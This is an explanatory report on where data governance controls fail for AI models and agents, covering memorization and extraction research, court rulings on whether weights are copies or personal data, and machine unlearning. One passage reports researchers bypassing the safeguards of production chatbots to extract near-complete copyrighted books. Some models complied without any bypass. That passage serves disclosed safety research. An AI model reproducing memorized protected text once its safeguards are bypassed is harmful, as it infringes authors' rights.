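# Where data governance controls break down when applied to AI models and agents

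## Data governance and what it assumes about data

Data governance is the set of decision rights, rules and records that an organisation uses to control the data it holds. It determines who may open a customer's file, how long the company keeps it, who is responsible for errors in it and what evidence remains if someone misuses it. The practice developed around databases. Many organisations now also run AI models trained on the contents of those databases, and agents, which use a model to carry out tasks such as answering mail or issuing payments. Applying the existing controls to these systems is a natural first step, since the staff, software and legal duties are already in place. How well the controls work there depends on what they assume about the thing they govern.

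### Data as an asset

The field's standard handbook, the Data Management Body of Knowledge from the professional association DAMA, defines data governance as "authority and control" over how an organisation manages its data assets, through planning, monitoring and enforcement (as reproduced in DAMA-RMC's *DMBoK Figure 14 Context Diagram*, 2023). Every organisation makes decisions about its data, but one with a governance programme makes them deliberately, by writing policies on access and quality, checking compliance and naming the people who resolve problems. *Data governance* (Abraham, Schneider and vom Brocke, 2019), a review of 145 research papers and practitioner publications, describes the purpose as raising the value of data and limiting the cost and risk that come with it.

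*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), a book-length preprint, traces how data governance became a concern of company boards. In the 1990s, data governance meant database structure and permissions, and the IT department handled it. Regulation then made the consequences of poor governance more serious. The preprint cites surveys of large firms in which the share with a chief data officer rose from 12% in 2012 to 67.9% in 2018, the year the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply.

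A data asset is data treated as something that someone can list, own, locate and dispose of. Official definitions are looser. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts any entity that consists of data, such as a database, a document, a web page or a service that gives access to an application's data. The state of Hawaii's *Data Glossary* adopts the NIST wording. The US federal government's *Glossary* calls the data asset "a deliberately abstract concept" that may cover an entire database or a single class of entry. An AI model stored on disk is a large file of numbers, so it fits the NIST definition, and a governance team that registers it alongside a customer table is applying that definition correctly.

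### The four controls

Take a retailer that holds a customer's address and the history of her complaints. Four controls apply to that data.

Lineage is the record of where data came from and what happened to it since. It lets someone trace a doubtful value back to its source and forward to everything that depends on it. Darapaneni and colleagues work through a small example, a public set of 303 heart-disease records with six missing values. Their program fills each gap with the most common value in its column. The table then looks complete, and only the lineage record shows that six of its entries are guesses. PROV, a widely used standard, divides such records into entities (the documents and data), activities (what someone did to them) and agents (the people or programs responsible). This sense of "agent" is wider than the one AI developers use. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar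 and Freeman, 2026) applies PROV to AI-written metadata.

Deletion removes data that the organisation no longer has a reason or a right to hold, so that nobody can use or leak it. Much of it is routine and follows a retention schedule, which sets an end date for each class of record. Some deletion happens on request. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, which lets them require an organisation to delete data about them in defined circumstances. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 contains a similar right.

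An access tier is a level of permission to read a class of data or use a class of model. Tiers limit information to the people whose work requires it. At the retailer, a warehouse clerk can see the customer's address, and a complaints manager can also see the complaints.

An audit log records who did what to which resource and when, as events happen, so that an investigator can later establish the facts without relying on the word of the people involved. NIST's *audit log* entry gives more than one definition. One requires "documentary evidence of specific events", while another describes a chronological record of system activities, which a list of timestamps can satisfy even if it proves very little.

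The controls depend on one another. The retailer can't delete a customer's data without lineage to find the copies, and it needs a log to show a regulator that it deleted them.

### Five assumptions

All of this works on the customer's address because the address has properties so ordinary that policies rarely mention them.

- **The retailer can list it.** A data catalogue, which is an organised inventory of data assets, has an entry for the customer table.
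- **It has a location.** The table sits on known servers, with known backups.
- **Someone can separate it from other objects.** Deleting her row leaves the next customer's row untouched.
- **It stays the same between checks.** The address changes only when a person or a known program edits it, so an inspection on Monday still holds on Tuesday unless the log shows an edit.
- **It does nothing by itself.** An address never posts a letter. Someone with permission reads it and posts one.

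Different controls depend on different assumptions in that list. Deletion depends most on location and separation. Lineage requires objects distinct enough to trace from one step to the next. Access tiers depend heavily on the last assumption, because deciding who may read a record is a sufficient safeguard only if every consequence must pass through a reader the organisation can hold to account.

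Ordinary data often falls short of these conditions too. Akhtar and Freeman cite Google's Goods system, which works out descriptions for billions of datasets after they are created, because asking engineers to document them in advance did not scale. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the 2017 Equifax breach, in which attackers took data on about 147 million people through a flaw in web software. A patch had been available since 7 March, but the company's scan on 15 March missed the vulnerable system, and a congressional investigation later named an incomplete software inventory among the causes. More work closes the gap in both cases, since Google can build a better catalogue and Equifax could have kept a full inventory. It is less clear that any amount of record-keeping would restore the missing property in AI systems.

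### What models and agents put in doubt

The same retailer has fine-tuned a general-purpose language model on transcripts of its support calls. A model turns an input, such as a customer's question, into an output, such as a reply. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on many examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the weights slightly to shrink the difference. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples.

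Weights satisfy most of the five assumptions. The retailer can list the model file, knows which server holds it, and can confirm that it hasn't changed since last month. The file also does nothing while it sits on a disk. But weights don't satisfy the assumption of separation. Each transcript changes a large number of weights, which many other transcripts also change, so what the model learned about one customer has no obvious location in the file, unlike her row in a table. Models also sometimes encode particular training examples closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorization, so the retailer cannot assume that training averaged her details away.

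A retrieval index is a searchable store from which software fetches passages to give a model when it answers. To build one, engineers usually cut documents into passages and convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. An index is much closer to a database than a model's weights are, since its entries have locations and an administrator can remove them one at a time. It is less like a database in whether its contents are listed and whether they stay the same. A catalogue that lists a complaint may not list the passages cut from it. Darapaneni and colleagues also warn that if an engineer swaps in a different embedding model, earlier comparisons between passages become invalid without any visible error, even though no document has changed.

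Agent memory consists of the notes, summaries and profiles that an agent keeps between tasks. Because the agent adds and rewrites entries as it works, the assumptions that data can be listed and that it stays the same are seriously doubtful here. Darapaneni and colleagues hold that most organisations have no retention rule for agent memory because nobody decided to store it. This is their judgement rather than a measurement, but the explanation is plausible, since a retention schedule covers only the classes of record that someone thought to include.

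Finally, the retailer runs an agent, a system in which a model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. A tool call is a request to outside software, such as sending an email or changing a database. The retailer's agent can read the support mailbox, issue refunds and write to the customer database. It looks up earlier complaints in a retrieval index and keeps notes. The model still only produces text. When that text contains a refund request, ordinary code around the model passes the request to the payment system, using credentials the retailer supplied.

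AI agents break the assumption that the thing being governed does nothing by itself, and they weaken the assumption that it stays the same. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) stresses that an agent may not take the same steps twice, and that the breaches organisations worry about, such as data leaving the company, arise from sequences of actions. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a complaint and to send email, but emailing the complaint to a stranger is a leak. Frameworks written for AI have difficulty with agents too. According to *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), existing AI governance frameworks were designed for systems whose outputs a person reviews, whereas an agent may have taken several consequential steps before any person looks.

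### Records that hold still

One response is to add to the list of governed objects. *Artificial Intelligence Governance for Businesses* (Schneider, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) observed that the 2019 framework covered only data, and added models and whole AI systems. It still treats what is governed as an asset, and one of the six parts of its definition is a focus on AI "as a strategic asset". DAMA is moving the same way more slowly. It describes the 2024 revision of its handbook as a maintenance release that left the framework and scope unchanged. A third edition, begun publicly as a project in June 2025, will cover AI while keeping what DAMA calls the foundational principles.

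Darapaneni and colleagues argue that a longer list is not enough. Classical controls, they write, assume "an object that holds still long enough to be governed", meaning a record with an owner, a source, a list of permitted readers and a retention period. They say AI systems that generate content or act depart from this in four ways. First, the system produces information that nobody collected. Second, its output is probabilistic, so the same question can get different answers, and an answer is influenced by source records without copying any of them. Third, it keeps conversations, plans and profiles that shape later outputs. Fourth, its output can become an action, whose results return as new data. They write this last point as a loop, Dₜ → AIₜ → Aₜ → Dₜ₊₁, where D is the data available at time t, AI the system's processing and A the action it takes. The loop is illustrative and has no quantities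 to estimate. At the retailer, a refund adds a line to the customer's history, and the agent reads that line the next time the customer writes.

They propose seven information states in place of the single stored record, and each state raises its own governance questions. The scheme is their own synthesis. They offer it as a working vocabulary and don't claim that the field has adopted it. The retailer examples below were added for this report.

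| State | What it covers | At the retailer | What governance has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | What people supply or systems observe | The address she typed in | Little that is new: source, owner and schedule are known |
| Retrieved | What software selects from a store for a task | An old complaint the agent looks up | Which store and query it came from, and whether the requester may see it |
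| Transformed | Data after cleaning, joining, splitting or embedding | Her complaint as indexed passages | Whether the embeddings leak the meaning of the text |
| Inferred | Attributes or predictions a model derives | A guess that she is about to switch to a competitor | Whether this is personal data, though she never supplied it |
| Generated | Text, images, code or records a model produces | A draft reply to her | Whether it is true, and when it becomes a record |
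| Remembered | What a system retains across interactions | A note that she dislikes vouchers | Who may inspect it, and when it expires |
| Acted-upon | Information that has changed something outside the system | The complaint that led to a refund | Who had authority, and whether anyone can reverse it |

The table is most useful for exposing material that a retention schedule misses, such as the guess that she may leave. It helps less with the fine-tuned model because weights have no row of their own. They result from transforming the transcripts, and they also retain something across interactions. Darapaneni and colleagues cover weights elsewhere in the book, as one of eight places where a generative system keeps information. Their account of an object that keeps changing fits an agent at work far better than a model file, which does not change and is hard to govern because it has no separable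 parts.

### A request to be deleted

Suppose the customer now asks the retailer to delete her data. An administrator can remove her address from a table in a minute, but deleting the transcripts of her calls would not undo what a model has already learned from them. The index may hold passages from her complaints, and the agent's notes may describe her. Last spring the agent refunded her for a broken kettle, and erasing the record of the payment would not return the money. The log of that refund contains her name, but it is also the retailer's evidence that the refund was proper. The agent may also be the first to read her deletion request in the support mailbox, and it has permission to write to the customer database. Whether it should act on such a message is a matter of action control, meaning rules on what a system may do with its access, checked when it acts.

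We can assess whether a control works in a case like this by asking what the control is for, what must be true of the thing it governs, whether that is true of weights and of a running agent, and, where it is not, what else could serve the purpose. Weights and agents need separate answers because they tend to fail different assumptions.

Purpose comes first because a control can run as designed and still fail to achieve it. Akhtar and Freeman describe reviewers who approve an AI system's proposals with a single click, so the record shows that a person approved the decision but not what that person checked. A purpose may also be achievable when the control cannot run. The retailer may be unable to find the customer's share of the weights, but if she wants to keep anyone from learning her address or complaints from the model, there may be other ways to do that. An alternative might not satisfy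 the law, however, since a statute can require the erasure itself and not only the protection it was meant to give.

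## Stored data: whether a model contains what it was trained on

How the retailer should govern its fine-tuned model depends heavily on whether the model contains the customer's complaints. If it does, deleting her transcripts leaves a copy in the model, which someone with access may be able to read. If the model learned only how customers tend to complain, someone could learn no more about her from its weights than from a training manual. Researchers can test which is true for a given text and model, and the results vary widely between texts. Courts and regulators disagree on the question.

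### Memorization, extraction and their lookalikes

Extraction means getting a model to output memorized training text word for word, or nearly so. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) treat memorization as broader, because it covers reconstructing training data by examining the model through any means, including prompting. A successful extraction therefore proves memorization. They quote an earlier paper in which Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue that extracted text must have been in the model before it came out: "There is nowhere else it could be." A failed extraction proves little, since a different prompt might have worked.

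*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses "memorization" more broadly, to mean at a high level that someone can recover from a model whether it was trained on a particular example. This is a weaker condition than being able to reproduce the example, but it can still do harm. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on letters to its patients, confirming that a letter was in the training set reveals that its recipient was a patient.

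Generalization, the use of patterns learned from many examples to handle new cases, can produce output that looks memorized. The retailer's model might write "I'm sorry to hear that your kettle arrived damaged", and that exact sentence may appear in a transcript. The model could produce it without storing any individual call, because thousands of calls contain something similar.

Retrieval is even easier to confuse with memorization. If the retailer's agent quotes the customer's complaint in full, software may have just fetched it from the index, and the weights may contain none of it. The same confusion arose in a case now before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, alleged that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and that the Gemini chatbot then reproduced them. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026),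 whose role is to propose a solution to the court's judges, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained on these articles. The chatbot had presumably fetched them from the web to answer users' questions. An organisation investigating its own leak can often tell whether retrieval was the source by switching it off and asking again.

### How the standard test works

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard test for memorization uses 100 tokens of known training text. The tester gives the model the first 50, the prefix, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, the suffix. Fifty tokens are somewhat fewer than 40 English words. A model that has not memorized the passage is very unlikely to match the whole suffix, unless the passage is formulaic.

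In the simplest version, the model always picks the likeliest next token, a setting known as greedy decoding, and the result is a yes or a no. Deployed models usually draw each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can yield different text each time. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculate how likely the exact suffix is:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first token of the true suffix given the prefix, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the prefix and the first token, and so on. The product of fifty such probabilities is small unless each is very close to 1. If each token has a probability of 90%, the whole suffix has a probability of about 0.5%. Ordinary prose has many places where several words would fit, and a model that has not seen the passage divides the probability among them.

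Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted when p, the probability that the model generates it word for word, is at least 0.1%. This requires an average probability of about 87% per token (a geometric mean). For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 30B reached a p of 35.2%, so it would produce the exact wording about once in every three attempts. A tester can calculate p without making repeated attempts by running the true text through the model once and reading off the token probabilities.

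Cooper and colleagues defend a threshold as low as one in a thousand as scientific evidence of memorization, because text that a model has not memorized almost never scores that high. They accept that the law might need a stricter one. If reproducing a passage once takes thousands of prompts, the practical risk may be limited. But they also mention later work of their own in which passages near the threshold often came out almost verbatim on a single attempt with greedy decoding. The exact-match test had missed these near-copies, which differed by a word or two, because it counted only outputs in which every token was right.

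For longer texts, Ahmed and colleagues measure near-verbatim recall. They compare everything the model wrote with the original book and calculate what share of the book the long, unbroken stretches of exact or almost exact matches cover. They exclude short matches because any two English novels have short phrases in common.

Both measures require the tester to have the original text, which limits their use for data governance. The retailer can check whether its model reproduces a particular transcript, but it cannot get a list of everything the model has memorized. After deleting the transcript, the retailer can no longer run that check.

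The 50-token test also works better for passages than for facts. A customer's address might be only a dozen tokens long, and a model could output it in a sentence that appears in no transcript. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model won't output any information about the customer.

### A few books almost whole

Earlier studies mostly reported averages, such as the share of randomly chosen passages that a model could complete. An average doesn't show whether a model contains a particular book. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights). The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used for training. The researchers moved a 100-token window along each book ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. They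 overlapped the windows because they did not know where the developers had cut the text during training.

Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. Given only the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the book under a deterministic setting. This result also answers the reasonable objection that the standard test's 50-token prefix gives the model a lot of help, since a few words cannot contain the text of a novel.

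Those models were raw text-completers without the safeguards of a commercial product. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four production models by giving each one the opening of a book and asking it to continue. If the reply matched at least 60% of the next stretch of the book in one unbroken run, they kept asking for more until the model refused, signalled the end of the book or used up the budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. The researchers bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 first.

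| Model | Near-verbatim recall of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Safeguards bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These percentages are not a reliable ranking of how much each model had memorized, because the settings differed between models, each figure comes from a single run, and Ahmed and colleagues do not claim to have extracted as much as possible. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% mainly reflects where it stopped. Recall gives only a minimum for memorization, so the model's weights might hold the rest of the book or very little of it.

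*Harry Potter* was also unusual. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books in copyright, and most of their runs recovered 10% or less of the book. They had mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily, so a random selection would probably have yielded less. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of each of four books, two in copyright and two in the public domain.

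Newer models have since replaced all four. The researchers told the companies about the problem in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing, when the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Memorization and safeguards differ between models, so anyone relying on a newer model has to test it and cannot apply these figures to it.

### How much a model could hold

A model can memorize only so much, because a file of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that limit by training models on random strings of bits. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorizing them. The researchers measured memorization by how many fewer bits someone would need to write the strings down with the model's help. As they enlarged the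 dataset, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model's weights).

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the calculation is:

70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits ≈ 31.5 billion bytes, or 31.5 GB

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 15 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes of text, around 1,900 times the model's estimated capacity. Even compressed to an eighth of its size, the text would be nearly 240 times that capacity. The model therefore cannot have stored all of its training text, although Cooper and colleagues describe authors' lawyers portraying language models as giant copy machines that store the works they trained on.

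The estimated capacity is still far more than a single novel needs. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or about 0.27 MB, so 31.5 GB could hold more than 116,000 books of that length without compression. Technology companies reject the comparison to a copy machine and say that models contain only statistical correlations, but the capacity estimate doesn't show that those correlations can't amount to a complete novel.

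The 31.5 GB figure is rough. Morris and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their result to 70 billion means extrapolating by a factor of about 47. Their estimate also rose slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, when they doubled the numerical precision of the weights. Real training also differs from training on random bits, because a language model must use part of its capacity for grammar, facts and everything else that makes it useful. The estimate is best read as a rough ceiling on the total amount stored, and it doesn't identify which texts make up that total.

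Repetition in the training data explains much of why models memorize some texts and not others. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) reports that extracting training text succeeds more often with larger models, longer prompts and passages that occur more times in the training data. A famous novel turns up in pirated copies, reviews and fan sites that quote it, and each time a passage recurs, training adjusts the weights towards the same continuation. An obscure novel may occur once, and later adjustments for other texts can largely undo its effect. Predictable text is probably also easier to memorize, because a model that already writes fluent English needs to store only the points where the book differs from what the model would have predicted. Even so, Cooper and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands what determines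 which texts a model memorizes.

Rare wording, as well as repetition, can make a model more likely to memorize a passage. When Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from ordinary text, the passages their models memorized most tended to contain rare words. An unusual surname or product code may therefore be at more risk of being memorized than a standard apology.

The retailer's call transcripts could fit in a model's weights, unlike the web, which is far too large. Suppose the retailer has 100,000 transcripts of about 5,000 characters each. That is 500 MB of text, under 2% of the estimated capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model. Earlier training has already used much of that capacity, and a short round of fine-tuning may memorize very little. But engineers often train on a small dataset several times, and a customer who calls every month repeats her own details, so the model may still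 memorize some of them. The retailer can't rule this out from the model's size, so it would have to test.

### Whether weights are personal data

Under copyright law, the issue is whether a model's weights reproduce an author's expression, whereas data protection law covers information about people however it is worded. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable living person, and counts storing data as processing it. If the weights hold personal data, an organisation is processing that data simply by storing them, and people's rights over their data, including the right to erasure, may apply to the weights too.

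The data protection authority of Hamburg concluded in a 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that large language models do not store personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and turns them into mathematical relationships, leaving no record about an individual that anyone could look up. On this view, keeping a language model does not count as processing personal data, and people's rights apply to the inputs and outputs of the system built around the model. Models sometimes output personal data, but the authority did not accept this as proof of storage, because a model can generate a true statement by coincidence.

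That reply is somewhat convincing for short facts, since a model asked for a stranger's birthday will sometimes guess correctly. It is hardly convincing for long passages, and the book experiments that came after the paper make it hard to maintain that training always makes text unrecoverable. A model that can store a novel can also store a customer's complaint, but it takes evidence to establish whether it has stored a particular one.

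The European Data Protection Board, which promotes consistent application of EU data protection law across countries, took that approach in its *Opinion 28/2024* of December 2024. It declined to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous and called for case-by-case decisions. For a model to count as anonymous, there must be an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

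This test fits the evidence on memorization better than Hamburg's general rule because it allows for differences between models, but it is also harder to satisfy. The retailer would need to show that extraction is unlikely for anyone in its transcripts, and the standard extraction test, which is built around 50-token passages, is poor at finding addresses and phone numbers. A good average result would not be enough either, because the model could still easily reproduce a few people's details.

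The legal definition of personal data may change, which could affect whether a model's weights count as personal data. The European Commission proposed changing the definition in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), a summary of a paper by the law professor Douwe Korff, that proposal has been withdrawn but attempts to revive it continue. Korff argues that adopting it would fundamentally undermine data protection in the EU.

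### Whether weights are copies

Courts in London and Munich gave conflicting answers in November 2025, a week apart. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty argued before the High Court in London that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs. The judge disagreed because she found that the model's weights, though changed by exposure to the photographs, did not store or reproduce the photographs. She held that something that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

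In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the German music collecting society GEMA showed that ChatGPT would output the lyrics of well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that both the memorization of the lyrics in the model and their reproduction in the outputs infringed copyright. OpenAI's appeal was still pending when Ahmed and colleagues published in January 2026.

The Munich court has since ruled the same way in a case against Suno, whose model generates music. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, reports the judgment based on a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The court examined six sample compositions and found that memorization in the model was itself an act of reproduction in Germany, separate from the copying during training and from the songs the model generated. It compared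 the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording. Those formats discard some of the original information, and the numbers in the file look nothing like a picture or a song, but few people would deny that the file contains one.

The MP3 comparison works well against the argument that weights are only numbers, since every digital copy is only numbers. It describes a whole model less well, because an MP3 player produces the same song from the file every time, while a language model may need a particular prompt and may produce the memorized text only on some attempts. The comparison is close for *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, because a few opening words reliably produced the book. Cooper and colleagues found little or no memorized text for most of the 200 books they tested.

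The London and Munich rulings also conflict more in their wording than in their evidence. GEMA had lyrics that the model had output, while Getty's argument rested mainly on how Stability AI had made its model, and much less on showing that particular photographs could be recovered from the weights. A court that followed the London reasoning might still find that a model contains a copy if someone extracted one in front of it. But the disagreement isn't purely about evidence, and The Freelance describes the Suno judgment as directly contradicting the London one.

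American courts have not yet settled whether a model contains what it was trained on, and more than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI are pending. In the two US decisions that Ahmed and colleagues discuss, the authors who sued presented no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. They consider this the most likely result under current law but unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

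A functional rule follows the risk, but it makes a file's status depend on things outside it. If a company adds a filter that blocks song lyrics, the lyrics become harder to extract through its product, but the weights don't change. If the company then publishes the weights, anyone can run them without the filter. The same weights might then count as a copy in one setting and not in the other, which is awkward for a data catalogue that gives each asset a fixed description.

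The European Union's highest court could resolve the split between national courts, at least for its member states. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), an online forum for legal scholars, EU law has to decide whether the exception for text and data mining covers the training of generative models, and whether a trained model is itself a potentially illegal copy. The exception lets people copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them. It was no defence in the Suno case, because the court found that Suno had bypassed download restrictions to obtain the songs.

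Szpunar's opinion of 3 November 2026 discusses training at length. He advises that the exception generally permits the copying involved, and he examines "the trained model in itself" separately from the stages that lead up to it. But he considers the whole subject of training hypothetical in this case, for lack of evidence that Google trained on the publisher's articles, and he warns that some of his views on it are provisional. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he wants the judges to declare the training questions inadmissible and rule only on the chatbot's answers. He suggests that a publisher's rights over those answers may depend on whether the chatbot got past a barrier such as a paywall, and on whether its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs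 the original. His opinion does not bind the judges, but if they follow it, their judgment will deal with retrieved articles and leave the legal status of weights unchanged.

Cooper and colleagues point out that if a court finds that a model's weights are an infringing copy, it could order the model destroyed, just as courts have ordered the destruction of bootleg DVDs. Unlike destroying a shop's bootlegs, which leaves its lawful stock intact, destroying a model because it contains one novel would also destroy everything else it had learned.

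## Deletion from a trained model

Destroying a model is a drastic way to remove one novel, and it is even harder to justify for one customer's data. But the retailer still has to answer her request, and it isn't obvious what would count as deleting her data from a model already trained on it.

### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the GDPR requires an organisation to erase personal data about someone "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. For the retailer's customer, the likely grounds are that the company no longer needs the data, that she has withdrawn the consent it relied on, or that she objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue. Exceptions allow the retailer to keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, for example. Under Article 12 it normally has one month to act, and it can take two more if the request is complex.

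A row in a table can meet this requirement because an administrator can search for the customer's number, delete the row and repeat the search to confirm that the row is gone.

None of these steps works on weights. A company can instead delete the example from the training data and train a new model (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). Many machine learning researchers read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as training data. Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still disputed and depends partly on whether the weights hold personal data. They consider it extreme to read the article as requiring a company to erase a whole model at the request of one of the thousands of people in its training data.

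### What counts as unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it is close to one trained without a stated set of data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the formal definition. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, the examples whose influence the company wants to remove. R is everything else in D. An unlearning procedure takes the model trained on D and produces an updated model, Θ′. Training from scratch on R would have produced a different model, Θ_R. Unlearning is exact if

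L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R)

where L(·) is the probability distribution over possible models. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, such as the order in which the examples arrive. Two runs on identical data give different weights, so it would make no sense to require the updated model to match one particular retrained model.

Exact unlearning is rarely practical for large models, so researchers also use an approximate version, borrowed from a privacy technique called differential privacy. For every set A of possible models, it requires

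Pr[Θ′ ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ A] + δ

and the same inequality with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. The number ε limits how much more likely any outcome can become, and δ is a small extra allowance. Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.00001. If retraining would produce a model that reveals the customer's address 10% of the time, the unlearning procedure may produce one at most about 11.05% of the time.

That example also shows that unlearning doesn't guarantee the model will never output her address. If the retrained model could infer it from other sources, the unlearned model is allowed to do so too. Questioning the finished model also can't confirm exact unlearning. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, stresses that equal distributions are a much stronger condition than agreement on a finite set of prompts. An auditor who wants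 proof of exact unlearning therefore has to examine how the company produced the model.

### Retraining only part of a model

The simplest exact method is to remove the forget set from the training data and retrain from scratch. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. SISA splits the training data into equal parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. It then combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. Each example influences only one model, so deleting an example requires retraining only that model.

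With 20 shards, a single request requires retraining a twentieth of the system. If several requests arrive together, some will fall in the same shard. For S shards and k requests about randomly placed examples, any particular shard escapes one request with probability 1 − 1/S, and it escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

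With 20 deletion requests on 20 shards, the company would expect to retrain 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 12.8, of its 20 models, which saves only about a third of the work of retraining them all. With 100 requests, it would expect to retrain 19.9 of them and save almost nothing.

Slicing further reduces the amount of retraining. Within each shard, the company adds the training data in stages and saves a copy of the model before each stage. To delete an example, it can restart from the last copy saved before that example was added. Bourtoule and colleagues reported that SISA handled deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers.

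Those were classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model needs far more data, and twenty models each trained on a twentieth of it would probably write worse than one trained on all of it. The company would also have to run all twenty. Bogen and colleagues add that these methods require special training procedures from the start, so nobody can apply them to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B.

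The retailer can delete data more easily than its supplier can, because fine-tuning is short and fairly cheap. The retailer can keep the original weights, remove the customer's calls from the fine-tuning set and fine-tune again. It could do this once a month for all the requests it has received. This would be exact unlearning of the fine-tuning data, but it would not remove anything the supplier's model had already learned about her from the web.

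Retraining still requires the retailer to find everything that belongs in the forget set. Another caller may have mentioned her by name, or she may have phoned from her husband's account. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with photographs. A person's request might cover only pictures of them alone, or family photos as well, or even pictures where they appear in the background. Training sets are rarely organised by person, so someone has to decide which records the request covers.

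### Adjusting the weights

Because retraining a large model is so expensive, most research on language models tries to edit the existing weights. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of ordinary training for the forget set, making its text less probable. Engineers usually combine this with ordinary training on other text, so that the model doesn't lose its general abilities. Xu and colleagues write the combined objective as a weighted sum, here in simplified form:

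J = λ_f × (forget loss) + λ_r × (retain loss) + γ × (distance from the original weights)

The procedure adjusts the model's weights to make J small. The coefficients λ_f, λ_r and γ set the trade-off between thorough forgetting and general ability.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Its forget loss is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the unwanted text. This is about −4.6 when the probability is 1% and −9.2 when it is 0.01%, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. The procedure can therefore keep lowering this loss long after the model has stopped producing the text, and may badly damage the model.

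Negative preference optimization, which other researchers introduced in 2024, fixes this problem. It adapts a method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers, and treats the forget set as worse answers with no better ones to match. If r is the probability of the unwanted text under the new model divided by its probability under the original, the loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that controls how quickly the pressure fades. As r falls towards zero, so does the loss, and the procedure has less and less reason to change the weights further.

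Both methods target the probability of particular outputs, and a model can stop producing a text while retaining the information in it. Yoon and colleagues therefore classify them as suppression, which means stopping a model from outputting something without removing what it learned. They classify other popular methods similarly.

| Method | What it changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
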